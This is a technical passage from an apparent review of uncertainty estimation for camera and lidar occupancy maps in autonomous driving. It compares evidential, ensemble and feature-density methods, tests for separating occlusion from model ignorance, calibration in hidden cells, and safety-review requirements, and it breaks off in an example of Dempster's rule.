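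The normalisation matters because a network can map very different inputs to the same features. If the dragon's features match those of a van, its density is high and the dragon looks familiar. *OCCUQ* normalises only the head and assumes that the much larger network before it maps different inputs to different features. If that network gives the dragon and the van the same features, the head cannot separate them.

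The tests used camera images with five kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and missing cameras, each at three levels of severity. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen corrupted scene above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50 percent. For the region test, the researchers corrupted only the front camera.

| Method | AUROC, whole scene | AUROC, region | Time per frame | Memory |
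|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 54.12% | 50.01% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Dropout, five runs | 63.03% | 51.21% | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of three | 68.46% | 54.26% | 1.26 s | 21.3 GB |
| Ensemble of five | 69.58% | 55.26% | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| Feature density | 80.17% | 57.81% | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

For whole scenes, this is a clear improvement that takes very little extra computation. Locating the problem within a scene is much harder, and the score of 57.81 percent is close to guessing. With either feature density or the ensemble, a threshold that catches 95 percent of corrupted regions also flags about 94 percent of clean ones. The shortcuts helped only the deeper head, where they raised the scene score from 67.4 to 80.2 percent. The three-layer head scored slightly higher without them.

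The comparison with the ensemble is less fair than it looks because *OCCUQ*'s table scores ensembles and dropout by predictive entropy, which mixes occlusion uncertainty with model ignorance. *OCCUQ* also plots the ensemble's mutual information for snow but gives no AUROC for it. In that plot, feature density separated corrupted from clean scenes more clearly than mutual information did.

The corruptions also mix the two causes. A missing camera is unfamiliar to a network trained with six, and it leaves part of the street out of view. Training on recordings with a missing camera should make the features familiar, but the cells would still be hidden. The results do not show which of the two causes affected the score.

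Using one Gaussian per class can make this worse. Take a single feature, and suppose that visible free voxels cluster around −3 and hidden free voxels around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ten percent of the free voxels are hidden. One Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of −2.4 and a variance of 4.24. The dragon's feature is 0, where the training data contained almost nothing. Leaving the other classes aside, the log-likelihoods are:

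| Voxel | Feature | One Gaussian for "free" | Separate Gaussians for visible and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | −3 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| Road behind the van | 3 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| Dragon | 0 | −2.3 | −5.4 |

With one Gaussian, the road behind the van looks less familiar than the dragon, although the training data contained plenty of such road. With separate Gaussians, the dragon correctly looks less familiar than the road. The visibility entry recommended earlier is enough to fit them, and they add little computation.

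Feature density may be better at recognising unfamiliar conditions than at finding an unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* compares methods by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object, averaged over thresholds. An earlier density method reached 61.7 percent on photographs in conditions like those of the training data, but 0.8 percent on a set that included night and snow. A plausible reason is that night or snow makes the whole image look unfamiliar, so the object no longer stands out. On the second set, an ensemble reached 1.1 percent and dropout reached 4.9 percent. The best method, which was trained with examples of other unfamiliar objects, reached 95.1 percent.

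### Evidence totals and the case against them

An evidential network also needs only one run. The usual ignorance score is K/S, the unknown mass from the first section, and *probly* (2026), on uncertainty-aware machine learning, computes epistemic uncertainty this way. The score depends on a penalty in the training loss. In the form that *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) gives, the loss for one example is

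loss = ψ(S) − ψ(e(correct) + 1) + λ · penalty

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. The first two terms reward evidence for the correct state. The penalty, weighted by λ, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution with no evidence. A common version penalises only evidence for incorrect states. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the effect as pushing the total evidence to zero for misclassified examples.

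This version marks a hidden place as unfamiliar even when the network has nothing left to learn about it. Half of the hidden parking bays hold a car, so evidence for "free" is wrong half of the time, and so is evidence for "occupied". With λ = 1 and unlimited training examples, the loss is lowest at 0.33 units of evidence for each state, which gives an unknown mass of 0.75. Visible road is always free, so with the same training its evidence for "free" can grow without limit and its unknown mass approaches 0.

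*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) goes further, arguing that a network cannot learn how uncertain a probability is in the same way that it learns the probability itself. It can learn the probability that a bay is occupied because each label is a sample of what the bays contain. There are no samples of the probability, because its true value is fixed. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its belief on one probability. After one occupied bay out of two, it would put all its belief on 0.5, just as it would after 5,000 out of 10,000. A penalty prevents this, but it also influences how much uncertainty remains.

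Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out this influence for a family of losses whose penalty covers all of the evidence. If p_k is the true probability of state k, training drives the evidence towards

e(k) = p_k / λ, so that S = K + 1/λ

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. The table compares the unknown masses that the two penalties produce after unlimited training data:

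| Penalty | Visible road, always free | Hidden bay, occupied half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only on wrong evidence, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Only on wrong evidence, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| On all evidence, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| On all evidence, λ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the second penalty, occlusion alone does not raise the unknown mass, but more training data does not lower it either. In experiments on image classifiers, Shen and colleagues found that estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy rose. They also point out an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, who set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to 0 when it should be minus infinity. Correcting this error does not resolve the problem with evidential networks, because the new theorem also contradicts the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

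Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* by comparing the outputs with a reference distribution that a faithful method should estimate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) adds that an evidential network can give the same description to inputs with very different patterns of disagreement, because it describes its uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a fixed family of shapes.

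Defenders mostly accept the mathematics but argue that the score is still useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of user clicks, keeps evidential learning as a heuristic, arguing that combining a penalty that favors spread-out beliefs with stopping training early can give a reasonable proxy in practice. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) develops the method further with a model that learns from all training examples. Among the critics, Jürgens and colleagues concede that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a ranking, and Shen and colleagues consider evidential networks usable for this task.

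This defence covers only half of a vehicle's task. A ranking may be enough to flag the dragon, but with the first penalty it also places the hidden parking bay above the open road. Neither version gives an amount of ignorance that an engineer could subtract from the total uncertainty.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training an ensemble of networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The epistemic uncertainty of this final network did shrink with more data, and the network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The vehicle would run only the final network, but the engineer has to train all of them. The tests used small photographs rather than driving data.

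### Five methods on maps seen from above

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares most of these estimators on driving maps. The benchmark covers softmax entropy, an energy score computed from the network's raw outputs, ensembles of three networks, dropout with ten runs, and evidential networks. It uses nuScenes, Lyft and scenes from the CARLA simulator as data, and Lift-Splat-Shoot, Cross-View Transformer and Simple-BEV as camera architectures.

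To test for model ignorance, they treated motorcycles as the unfamiliar class in the real recordings and deer in CARLA. Some networks also trained on substitutes, which were bicycles in the real recordings and bears, horses, cows and elephants in CARLA. The results for nuScenes with Lift-Splat-Shoot were:

| Method | Substitutes in training | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | No | 0.584 | 0.00052 |
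| Energy | No | 0.602 | 0.00049 |
| Ensemble of three | No | 0.385 | 0.00016 |
| Dropout, ten runs | No | 0.411 | 0.00017 |
| Evidential | No | 0.717 | 0.00075 |
| Energy | Yes | 0.774 | 0.047 |
| Evidential | Yes | 0.889 | 0.315 |
| Evidential, full new method | Yes | 0.929 | 0.335 |

Without substitutes, no method is usable. An average precision of 0.00075 means nearly every flagged pixel is a false alarm. The evidential network had the highest AUROC here, but softmax entropy scored higher with Cross-View Transformer, and on CARLA with both architectures reported in the main results.

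The ensemble's AUROC of 0.385 is worse than guessing, so the three networks disagreed less about the motorcycles than about ordinary pixels. Perhaps they all mistook the motorcycles for background, like the five networks that agreed on the dragon's tail in the earlier example. Predictive entropy mixes the two causes of uncertainty, but these ensembles used the variance between predictions, so that mixing does not explain the poor result.

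The new method has three parts. The first is a loss called UFCE. If p is the probability of the correct class, UFCE replaces −ln p with −(1 − p)^γ ln p, averaged over the distribution that the evidence describes. With γ = 1, a pixel with p = 0.99 keeps only 1 percent of its former loss, so adding more evidence for it reduces the loss very little. The second part gives more weight to pixels with little evidence. The third pushes the evidence for the substitute objects towards zero.

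Adding the third part alone raised the average precision from 0.00075 to 0.315, which accounts for most of the improvement. UFCE mainly improved calibration. Without substitutes, UFCE lowered the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.518 with Lift-Splat-Shoot but raised it from 0.661 to 0.683 with Cross-View Transformer.

The main test is fairly easy because bicycles resemble motorcycles. Yu and colleagues also ran a test with road barriers as the unfamiliar class and traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles as substitutes. The full method reached an average precision of 0.215 with Lift-Splat-Shoot and 0.153 with Cross-View Transformer. Both scores are still far better than without substitutes, but an engineer cannot know how closely the next unfamiliar object will resemble the chosen substitutes, and it may resemble them less than a barrier resembles a traffic cone.

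### Unfamiliar objects among the voxels

*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced test sets with labels for individual voxels, which *OCCUQ* lacked. An image generator added objects from 26 unfamiliar categories to KITTI street scenes. Estimated depth gave each object a position in the voxel grid, and ray tracing accounted for occlusion. Three annotators checked more than 30,000 images, and the researchers kept 500 for each of two sets, VAA-KITTI and VAA-KITTI-360. A third set, VAA-STU, contains real obstacles recorded with lidar.

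OccOoD scores each voxel after the network has assigned it a class. For compact objects such as cars, the score measures how much the voxel's class scores differ in direction from the average for that class. For large areas such as road, the score is the prediction's entropy, given a lower weight. Voxels that the network predicts to be empty get the lowest score.

On VAA-KITTI, OccOoD reached an average precision of 31.8 percent when detections could be up to 1.2 metres off, compared with 27.1 percent for SGN, the network it builds on. The AUROC was almost the same, at 65.5 percent for OccOoD and 65.4 percent for SGN. The rule for empty voxels partly explains the difference between the two measures. Without it, OccOoD's average precision fell to 14.9 percent, but its AUROC rose to 76.6 percent.

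The rule also limits what the score can detect, because any part of the dragon that the network predicts to be empty gets the same score as clear air. Suppose the network predicts 95 percent of the ordinary voxels and two thirds of the dragon's voxels to be empty. Even if the remaining third of the dragon's voxels outrank every ordinary voxel, the AUROC cannot exceed 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.95/2 = 0.65. The road behind the van also gets the same score as clear air if the network predicts it to be free, whether or not the training data contained such places.

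In April 2026 the same group presented an improved method, *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the features of that class's voxels in training. A voxel's score is the largest of its distances from the typical features in the current scene, the typical class scores in that scene, and the prototype.

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 19.34 points in average precision on VAA-KITTI. The closest match in their detailed results is a gain of 19.64 points over SGN, from 8.22 to 27.86 percent, at a tolerance of 0.8 metres. At 1.2 metres, average precision rose from 22.9 to 62.7 percent. SGN slowed only slightly, from 7.6 to 7.0 frames per second. But the AUROC on VAA-KITTI rose only from 60.5 to 64.3 percent, and on the other two sets it fell slightly. The top of the ranking improved a great deal, but many unfamiliar voxels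 still rank low. One cause they name is small objects that the network fails to mark as occupied.

### Filling hidden voxels with known classes

ProOOD also uses its prototypes to complete hidden regions. If a voxel is out of view but probably occupied, the method compares its features x with the prototypes, gives nearer ones a larger weight w_k, and adds their weighted average:

new features = x + a · Σ w_k · prototype(k)

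The factor a starts at 0.2 and changes during training. This helps the network complete a partly hidden car, but it could also hide gaps in what the network has learned, because the anomaly score later measures the distance to the same prototypes.

For example, suppose the prototype for "car" is (1, 0), the prototype for "fence" is (0, 1), and a hidden part of the dragon has the features (0.3, −0.4). The anomaly score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the features and the prototype of the predicted class, here "car", so it starts at 0.40. If the weights fall off exponentially with squared distance, they are about 0.8 for "car" and 0.2 for "fence". The new features are then (0.46, −0.36), and the score drops to 0.21, so the voxel looks about half as unfamiliar even though no sensor has measured anything new.

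In the real system, further layers process the features before scoring, so the effect could be smaller or larger. The ablation of the filling step reports only occupancy accuracy, which rose from 43.7 to 44.1 percent IoU, not the detection of unfamiliar objects. In one published failure, ProOOD made the opposite error and marked heavily occluded background as unfamiliar. Both errors are therefore possible in hidden voxels, and the overall scores do not show how common each is.

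An engineer who wants the completed shapes can avoid much of the problem by computing the familiarity score from features taken before the filling step, using reference features from the same layer. The map should also mark the filled voxels, so that later software does not treat a low anomaly score there as evidence of a familiar scene.

### Choosing an estimator under a time limit

The time limit rules out fewer methods than one might expect. If the map has to be ready within 100 milliseconds, the running times that Yu and colleagues measured on one graphics processor leave these options:

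| Architecture | Energy | Evidential | Ensemble of three | Dropout, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 54 ms | 55 ms | 147 ms | 457 ms |
| Cross-View Transformer | 15 ms | 14 ms | 32 ms | 123 ms |

An ensemble fits easily with the faster architecture but takes three times as long to train. Dropout at test time is hard to justify in either case because it was slower than the ensemble and detected unfamiliar objects poorly.

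Feature density is a sensible default for detecting when a whole scene or camera input is unfamiliar. In *OCCUQ* it added 0.03 seconds to a run of 0.42 seconds, though that network was already too slow for a 100-millisecond limit. For individual objects such as the dragon, current evidence favors an evidential or energy-based network trained with substitutes, which the engineer should test on objects unlike those substitutes. If the network already predicts voxel classes, ProOOD's scores are another option. An engineer can use two of these methods together, since each adds little running time, but should store their scores separately.

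Ensembles are also useful outside the vehicle. Engineers searching recordings for scenes to label don't have a 100-millisecond limit, so they can run five networks and sort the scenes by mutual information. They should look at visible and hidden cells separately, or the top of the list may fill up with scenes of ordinary parking bays hidden behind vans.

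## Testing whether the two estimates are separate

The map can now hold two estimates for every cell, an occlusion estimate, such as the probability that the cell is hidden, and an ignorance estimate, such as an ensemble's mutual information or a feature density. To test whether each estimate responds only to its own cause, an engineer has to change one cause, keep the other fixed and record which estimates change.

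de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, start from an example much like the dragon and the van. If an image classifier fails on an unfamiliar object in full view, a human can name the object. If something blocks the view, a human can't help either, and the remedy is a new picture. They require each estimate to rise with its own cause (consistency) and not with the other one (orthogonality). Consistency alone proves little. The total uncertainty rises with both causes, so it would pass as an estimate of either.

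### Changing one cause at a time

The test starts from an ordinary street of a kind that is common in the training data. Each change is then compared with an unchanged control:

| Change | Cells to compare | Occlusion estimate | Ignorance estimate | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park a familiar van on the street | Road behind the van | Rises | Stays the same | Ignorance rises too, so it partly measures hiddenness |
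| Remove trams from the training data and retrain | Visible sides of trams | Stays the same | Rises | Only the occlusion estimate rises, or neither does |
| Place the dragon in full view | Near surface of the dragon | Stays the same | Rises | The dragon looks hidden, or looks like ordinary street |
| Let the dragon block the view of the road | Road behind the dragon | Rises | Rises | One estimate rises and the other doesn't |

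In the van test, the sensors stay in place, so the same cells are visible in one recording and hidden in the next. Both the van and the way it blocks the view have to be familiar from the training data. A lorry jackknifed across a junction would hide cells and also be an unfamiliar sight, which would change both causes of uncertainty. If the engineer inserts the van digitally, its artificial edges may also be unfamiliar. To check for this, the engineer can insert the same van close to a high wall, where it hides almost nothing new. If the ignorance estimate rises on the van's visible side there, the insertion is causing the rise.

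Retraining changes what the network has learned while the test recordings stay fixed. The same cells are hidden before and after, so any systematic change in the predicted probability that a cell is hidden is an error. The engineer should delete every training recording that contains a tram, because deleting only the labels would let the network learn trams as background. A network pretrained on other photographs may still recognize trams if those photographs included them.

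Retraining also needs two controls. Training a network with the same number of ordinary recordings removed instead shows the effect of having less data of any kind. Repeating the training with different starting weights shows how much the estimates vary by chance. De Jong and colleagues train for more passes when they use less data, so that the network isn't undertrained. Removing a whole district works the same way but changes buildings, road markings and traffic together.

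*OCCUQ* mentions removing objects and retraining as one way to test regions of a map. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it can expose evidential networks whose uncertainty does not fall as training data are added, a fault that Manchingal and colleagues point out. If the engineer restores 1, 10 and then 100 percent of the tram recordings and retrains each time, the ignorance estimate of such a network may hardly change.

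The dragon, like any solid object, also hides what is behind it. To limit the effect of this occlusion on the test, the dragon can stand directly in front of a high wall, and the comparison can include only cells on its near surface.

The last change has a mathematical limitation. De Jong and colleagues note that the two parts of the entropy split can sum to at most 0.693 nats for a cell with two states. In the earlier example of a cell behind the dragon, the average entropy was 0.59 nats, so mutual information could be at most 0.10 nats, and the ensemble reached this limit. Mutual information was 0.345 nats for the visible dragon, but the drop to 0.10 does not mean that the networks know more about the road behind it. Feature density and the spread of the networks' log-odds are better measures for this comparison because neither has such a limit.

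We can express leakage as the unwanted change divided by the wanted one. Suppose the ignorance estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.05 behind the van and from 0.02 to 0.32 on the dragon. The leakage is then 0.03/0.30, or 10 percent. With an alarm threshold of 0.04, that is enough for every parked van to trigger the alarm for unfamiliar scenes.

The number of voxels makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two thousand voxels behind one van share the same street and sensor data, so they amount to little more than one observation. Twenty vans on twenty streets are a much better test, and the engineer should calculate error margins from the variation between streets.

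### When pooled results mislead

Tests of unfamiliar inputs usually report an AUROC over all cells. This can make a score that knows nothing about familiarity look good. Take a test set with 1,000 unfamiliar and 1,000 familiar cells:

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 800 |
| Familiar | 800 | 200 |

Suppose the "ignorance" score is 1 for every hidden cell and 0 for every visible one. Among pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar cell, the unfamiliar cell is hidden and the familiar one visible in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. Both are hidden in 16 percent and both visible in another 16 percent. These ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80.

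Among visible cells alone, and among hidden cells alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The 0.80 comes entirely from unfamiliar cells being hidden more often.

For any test set, a score that detects only hiddenness reaches

pooled AUROC = ½ + ½ (a − b)

where a is the hidden share of the unfamiliar cells and b is the hidden share of the familiar ones. An engineer can compute this from the visibility map before running any network. A pooled result of 0.82 on this test set should be compared with 0.80, not with 0.50.

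Pooling visible and hidden cells can also make a good score look bad. Suppose a score ranks every unfamiliar cell above every familiar one within each group, but adds a large constant to every hidden cell. If 20 percent of the unfamiliar cells and 80 percent of the familiar ones are hidden, the pooled AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, even though the AUROC within each group is 1. Occlusion strongly affects this score, but the score would work with separate thresholds for visible and hidden cells.

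Engineers must therefore report results separately for visible and hidden cells. The two groups may still differ in other ways, such as distance from the sensor. Duan and colleagues pair ambiguous and stable voxels by class and position because the features of two arbitrary voxels also differ with the object and its surroundings. Engineers can match test cells in the same way.

An experiment on real wine data shows how much matching can matter. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained networks on chemical measurements of white wine and tested whether the networks' epistemic estimates could pick out red wine. Measuring only how far a wine lay from the training data gave an AUROC of 0.98. This AUROC fell to 0.54 when they compared only red and white wines at similar distances. The wines still differed,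 since a classifier trained on both kinds reached 0.95. Matching also changed the ranking of the methods, and ensembles scored highest, at 0.67.

The wine test shows that a nearly perfect AUROC can depend on one easily measured property. It is not an exact parallel to occlusion, because distance from the training data is a legitimate sign that an input is unfamiliar, while an object being hidden is not.

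Scores for whole scenes have a related problem. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, warn that averaging uncertainty over a medical image can make every large lung nodule look unfamiliar, because larger outlines contain more uncertain pixels. They divide by the length of the outline instead. On a driving map, a street full of parked vans has more hidden cells than an empty one, which alone may raise its average score, so the engineer should average over visible and hidden cells separately here too.

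### A blocked camera changes both causes

Mud on the front camera, like the missing cameras in *OCCUQ*'s test, hides part of the street and is also unfamiliar to the network. A score that detects hidden cells and a score that detects unfamiliar images would both rise, so neither test can show which kind of score an engineer has built.

Two further tests can separate occlusion from missing training data. The engineer can retrain the network with many recordings in which one camera image is black, which makes the blocked camera familiar without uncovering any cells. The engineer can also show the original network an image with its red and blue channels swapped, which makes the colours unfamiliar but keeps every object's outline and blocks none of the view. Fog and snow are unsuitable for this second test because they also reduce how far the cameras can see.

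| Front camera image | Training included such images | Expected occlusion estimate | Expected ignorance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Low | Low |
| Black | No | High | High |
| Black | Yes | High | Low |
| Red and blue swapped | No | Low | High |

The table applies to cells that only the front camera covers and that nothing in the street hides. When that camera is blocked, other cells may still be visible to a side camera or the lidar. *A Sim2Real Deep Learning Approach for the Transformation of Images* (2020), which casts virtual rays to label hidden ground, counts an object as occluded only if it is hidden from every camera. The engineer should apply the same rule and recompute the visibility map without the blocked camera.

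Cells that another camera still covers are a good extra check. Blocking the first camera does not hide them, so a high occlusion estimate there is wrong. A higher ignorance estimate may be correct, because the network combines features from all its cameras and this combination is new to it. If the network also uses earlier images, the camera has to stay blocked until the network no longer uses any image from it that shows the street.

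### General studies of separation

Most tests of whether the two estimates are separate have used photographs, tabular data and medical images. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two estimates interact and ensembles separated them best. Larger studies since then disagree about how to measure the separation.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They could apply the entropy split to twelve. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both parts rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. They concluded that the split does not separate the two uncertainties in practice.

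de Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test. If the true uncertainties occur together in a data set, correct estimates must be correlated as well. The AUROC example shows this. With 80 percent of the unfamiliar cells and 20 percent of the familiar ones hidden, the correlation between being hidden and being unfamiliar is 0.6. Two perfect estimates would have that correlation, and two uncorrelated ones would be wrong. *HybridFlow* (2025) nevertheless treats correlations closer to zero as a sign of better separation.

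The objection does not refute the 2024 result, because Mucsányi and colleagues had considered it. They compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who labelled the same photographs, and put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's output and a separate measure of distance from the training features.

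That pair is encouraging for a map that takes its two estimates from different sources. But Mucsányi and colleagues trained the distance measure on the same kind and strength of image corruption that it then had to detect, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was stronger. The feature-density method that *OCCUQ* adapts came last in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.675, so *OCCUQ*'s good results with it may not carry over to another network.

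Wizgall and colleagues propose settling the argument by subtracting the true correlation between the two uncertainties from the correlation between their estimates. They took 13 tables of real measurements and generated artificial target values by known random processes, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. The true correlation between noise and the uncertainty left by limited data averaged 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value in a task-by-task comparison. An evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.57, which is 0.15 above the true value, and one method based on decision trees reached 1.00.

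These figures partly support both sides, because some correlation between the two estimates is correct but some methods add much more. The result also depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. The ensemble had an excess of 0.10 when Wizgall and colleagues included the network's own prediction error in the definition. A small excess also does not make an estimate accurate. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

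De Jong and colleagues come closest to the protocol above because they changed one cause at a time. They trained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of the data to change epistemic uncertainty, and shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. They then calculated how closely each estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy.

On ImageNet, the mutual information of an ensemble trained from scratch met both requirements. It followed the loss of accuracy from missing data almost perfectly, and its correlation with the loss from shuffled labels was 0.015. The average entropy failed because, although it responded correctly to shuffled labels, it had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the loss from missing data. For a driving map, these results favour ensemble disagreement as the estimate of ignorance, and ray casting or a trained visibility output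 over average entropy as the estimate of occlusion.

How the ensemble is trained also affects how well the two estimates separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed. Both unwanted correlations were above 0.9, and the overall separation error rose from 0.332 to 0.545. Perception networks often start from pretrained image networks, so anyone who builds an ensemble this way should check whether its members still disagree about objects missing from the training data.

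However, shuffling labels is a poor substitute for occlusion by a parked van, because a van changes what the sensors measure and shuffling leaves the input unchanged. Christensen and colleagues criticise an earlier study of street scenes for flipping labels at random, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce that kind of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole data sets, which do not guarantee separation for a single image, let alone a cell.

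Christensen and colleagues used real disagreement between doctors instead. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five treatments of epistemic uncertainty and tested the 19 usable combinations on three sets of medical images. A plain ensemble of five networks did best overall. With the other methods, how well they detected unfamiliar images also depended on the choice of aleatoric model, which should not matter if the two estimates are separate. In nearly all combinations, the mutual information was less than a fifth of the average entropy, so a change in epistemic uncertainty would hardly show in the total.

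Ensembles do well in all four kinds of test, but none of these studies included streets with hidden cells. On the driving maps of Yu and colleagues, an ensemble did worse than chance at ranking unfamiliar motorcycles. The general results are a reason to include an ensemble in the comparison, but they can't replace a test on the vehicle's own map.

### Calibration in hidden cells

Even if the two estimates are separate, the probabilities of occupancy in hidden cells may be poorly calibrated, so that cells with a 2 percent prediction turn out to be occupied more or less often than that. The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

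calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total.

*Reliable and Calibrated Semantic Occupancy Prediction by Hybrid Uncertainty Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to voxel networks on the SemanticKITTI validation set. The calibration error for whether a voxel is occupied was 0.67 to 1.64 percent for four lidar networks and 4.85 to 6.45 percent for five camera networks. Camera networks had been catching up with lidar networks in accuracy but not in calibration.

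The ReliOcc method adds an uncertainty output for each voxel. During training, it adds random noise scaled to this uncertainty to the voxel's class scores. It also blends the features of random pairs of voxels, giving the more uncertain voxel the larger weight, which trains the network to compare their reliability. For the camera network SGN, this reduced the calibration error from 4.85 to 3.07 percent and raised the rejection ratio from 39.8 to 49.6 percent. The rejection ratio measures how well the confidence values pick out mistakes, with 0 for random rejection and 100 for rejecting every mistake first.

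Wang and colleagues give figures only for whole scenes, and these can look good even when errors in hidden cells are large. Suppose 95 percent of the cells are visible, with a confidence and an accuracy of 0.99, and the other 5 percent are hidden, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60. The calibration error is 30 percent in the hidden cells but only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percent overall, which is lower than that of any of the five camera networks. Errors can also cancel within a bin, which may show no error if its visible cells are right more often than predicted and its hidden cells less often.

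Existing recordings would be enough to separate the two groups. SemanticKITTI includes a lidar scan for every camera image, and its labels combine many scans. Ray casting in an image's scan would show which labelled voxels were hidden. The result would apply only to hidden places that a later scan reached.

For rare dangers, the engineer should also compare expected and actual counts. If a network gives each of 10,000 hidden cells a 2 percent chance of being occupied, about 200 should be. If 600 are, the calibration error is only 4 percentage points, but the network has underestimated the danger by a factor of three.

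Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw scores by one number that the engineer fits on separate data. For the camera network VoxFormer, it reduced the calibration error from 5.02 to 2.28 percent but lowered the rejection ratio from 36.6 to 33.6 percent. One number can't correct both visible and hidden cells if they err in opposite directions. Ray casting can identify the hidden cells while the vehicle drives, so the engineer can fit a separate number for each group.

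Conformal prediction needs the same precaution. It returns a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. *Α-OCC* adapts it to voxels, where some classes are far more common than others. If the chosen frequency is 95 percent and 5 percent of the voxels are hidden, sets that contain the right class for every visible voxel would still meet the target even if they missed it for every hidden one.

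### What to ask for in a safety review

Two international standards make these tests relevant to approval. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken. For example, a lidar that can't measure the road behind a van is working as designed. Under this standard, developers should identify such limits of sensors and algorithms, find the conditions that turn them into hazards, and search for unknown dangerous scenarios. Under ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers should specify what their training and test data must cover, look for gaps, and justify the data as sufficient for the intended use.

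A parked van mainly concerns the sensor limits in ISO 21448, while a missing class of object also concerns the data coverage in ISO/PAS 8800. A single pooled uncertainty score can't serve as evidence for both. A reviewer should request:

- the visibility map for every test recording, with the sensors and the ray rule behind it
- the AUROC for visible and for hidden cells, next to the pooled AUROC that the visibility map reaches by itself
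- the movement of both estimates under each of the four changes, with the number of separate streets and retraining runs
- a list of what the developer removed from the training data, including any data used for pretraining
- results for a blocked camera from networks trained with and without such images
- calibration in familiar hidden cells, with expected and actual counts of occupied ones
- proof that the developer fixed all thresholds before seeing the test recordings

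## Combining measurements over time without false certainty

The estimates tested so far come from single frames, but a vehicle's map combines many frames. A lidar that scans ten times a second adds ten measurements to each visible cell every second the car waits, and combining them removes much of the sensor noise. Combining a network's repeated predictions about a hidden cell in the same way can produce near certainty, although no sensor has measured anything there.

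### Three rules for adding up evidence

A map of log-odds updates each cell by addition:

L(new) = L(old) + log(p / (1 − p)) − L(prior)

Here p is the probability that the inverse sensor model gives for the current frame, and L(prior) is 0 for an even prior. Berlenko and Krinkin add 2 to L for an echo and subtract 0.5 for a ray that passes through. Three echoes give L = 6, or a probability of 0.998. They also clamp L between −10 and 10, so a cell at the upper limit returns to even odds after 20 passing rays.

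Summing the evidence from each frame is correct only if the measurements are independent given the true state of the cell. This means that if we know whether the cell is occupied, knowing the error in one frame must not help us predict the error in the next. Random noise in lidar distances roughly meets this condition, but a network's errors over ten frames of the same parked van do not.

For belief masses, the usual choice is Dempster's rule. Let f, o and u be the masses for free, occupied and unknown, with 1 for the map and 2 for the new measurement. Then

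K = f₁o₂ + o₁f₂

free = (f₁f₂ + f₁u₂ + u₁f₂) / (1 − K)

occupied = (o₁o₂ + o₁u₂ + u₁o₂) / (1 − K)

unknown = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

K measures the conflict between the two. Yager's rule uses the same products without the division, and adds K to the unknown mass instead. Suppose the map holds free 0.6 and unknown 0.4, and the new measurement is occupied 0.6 and unknown 0.4, so that K = 0.36:

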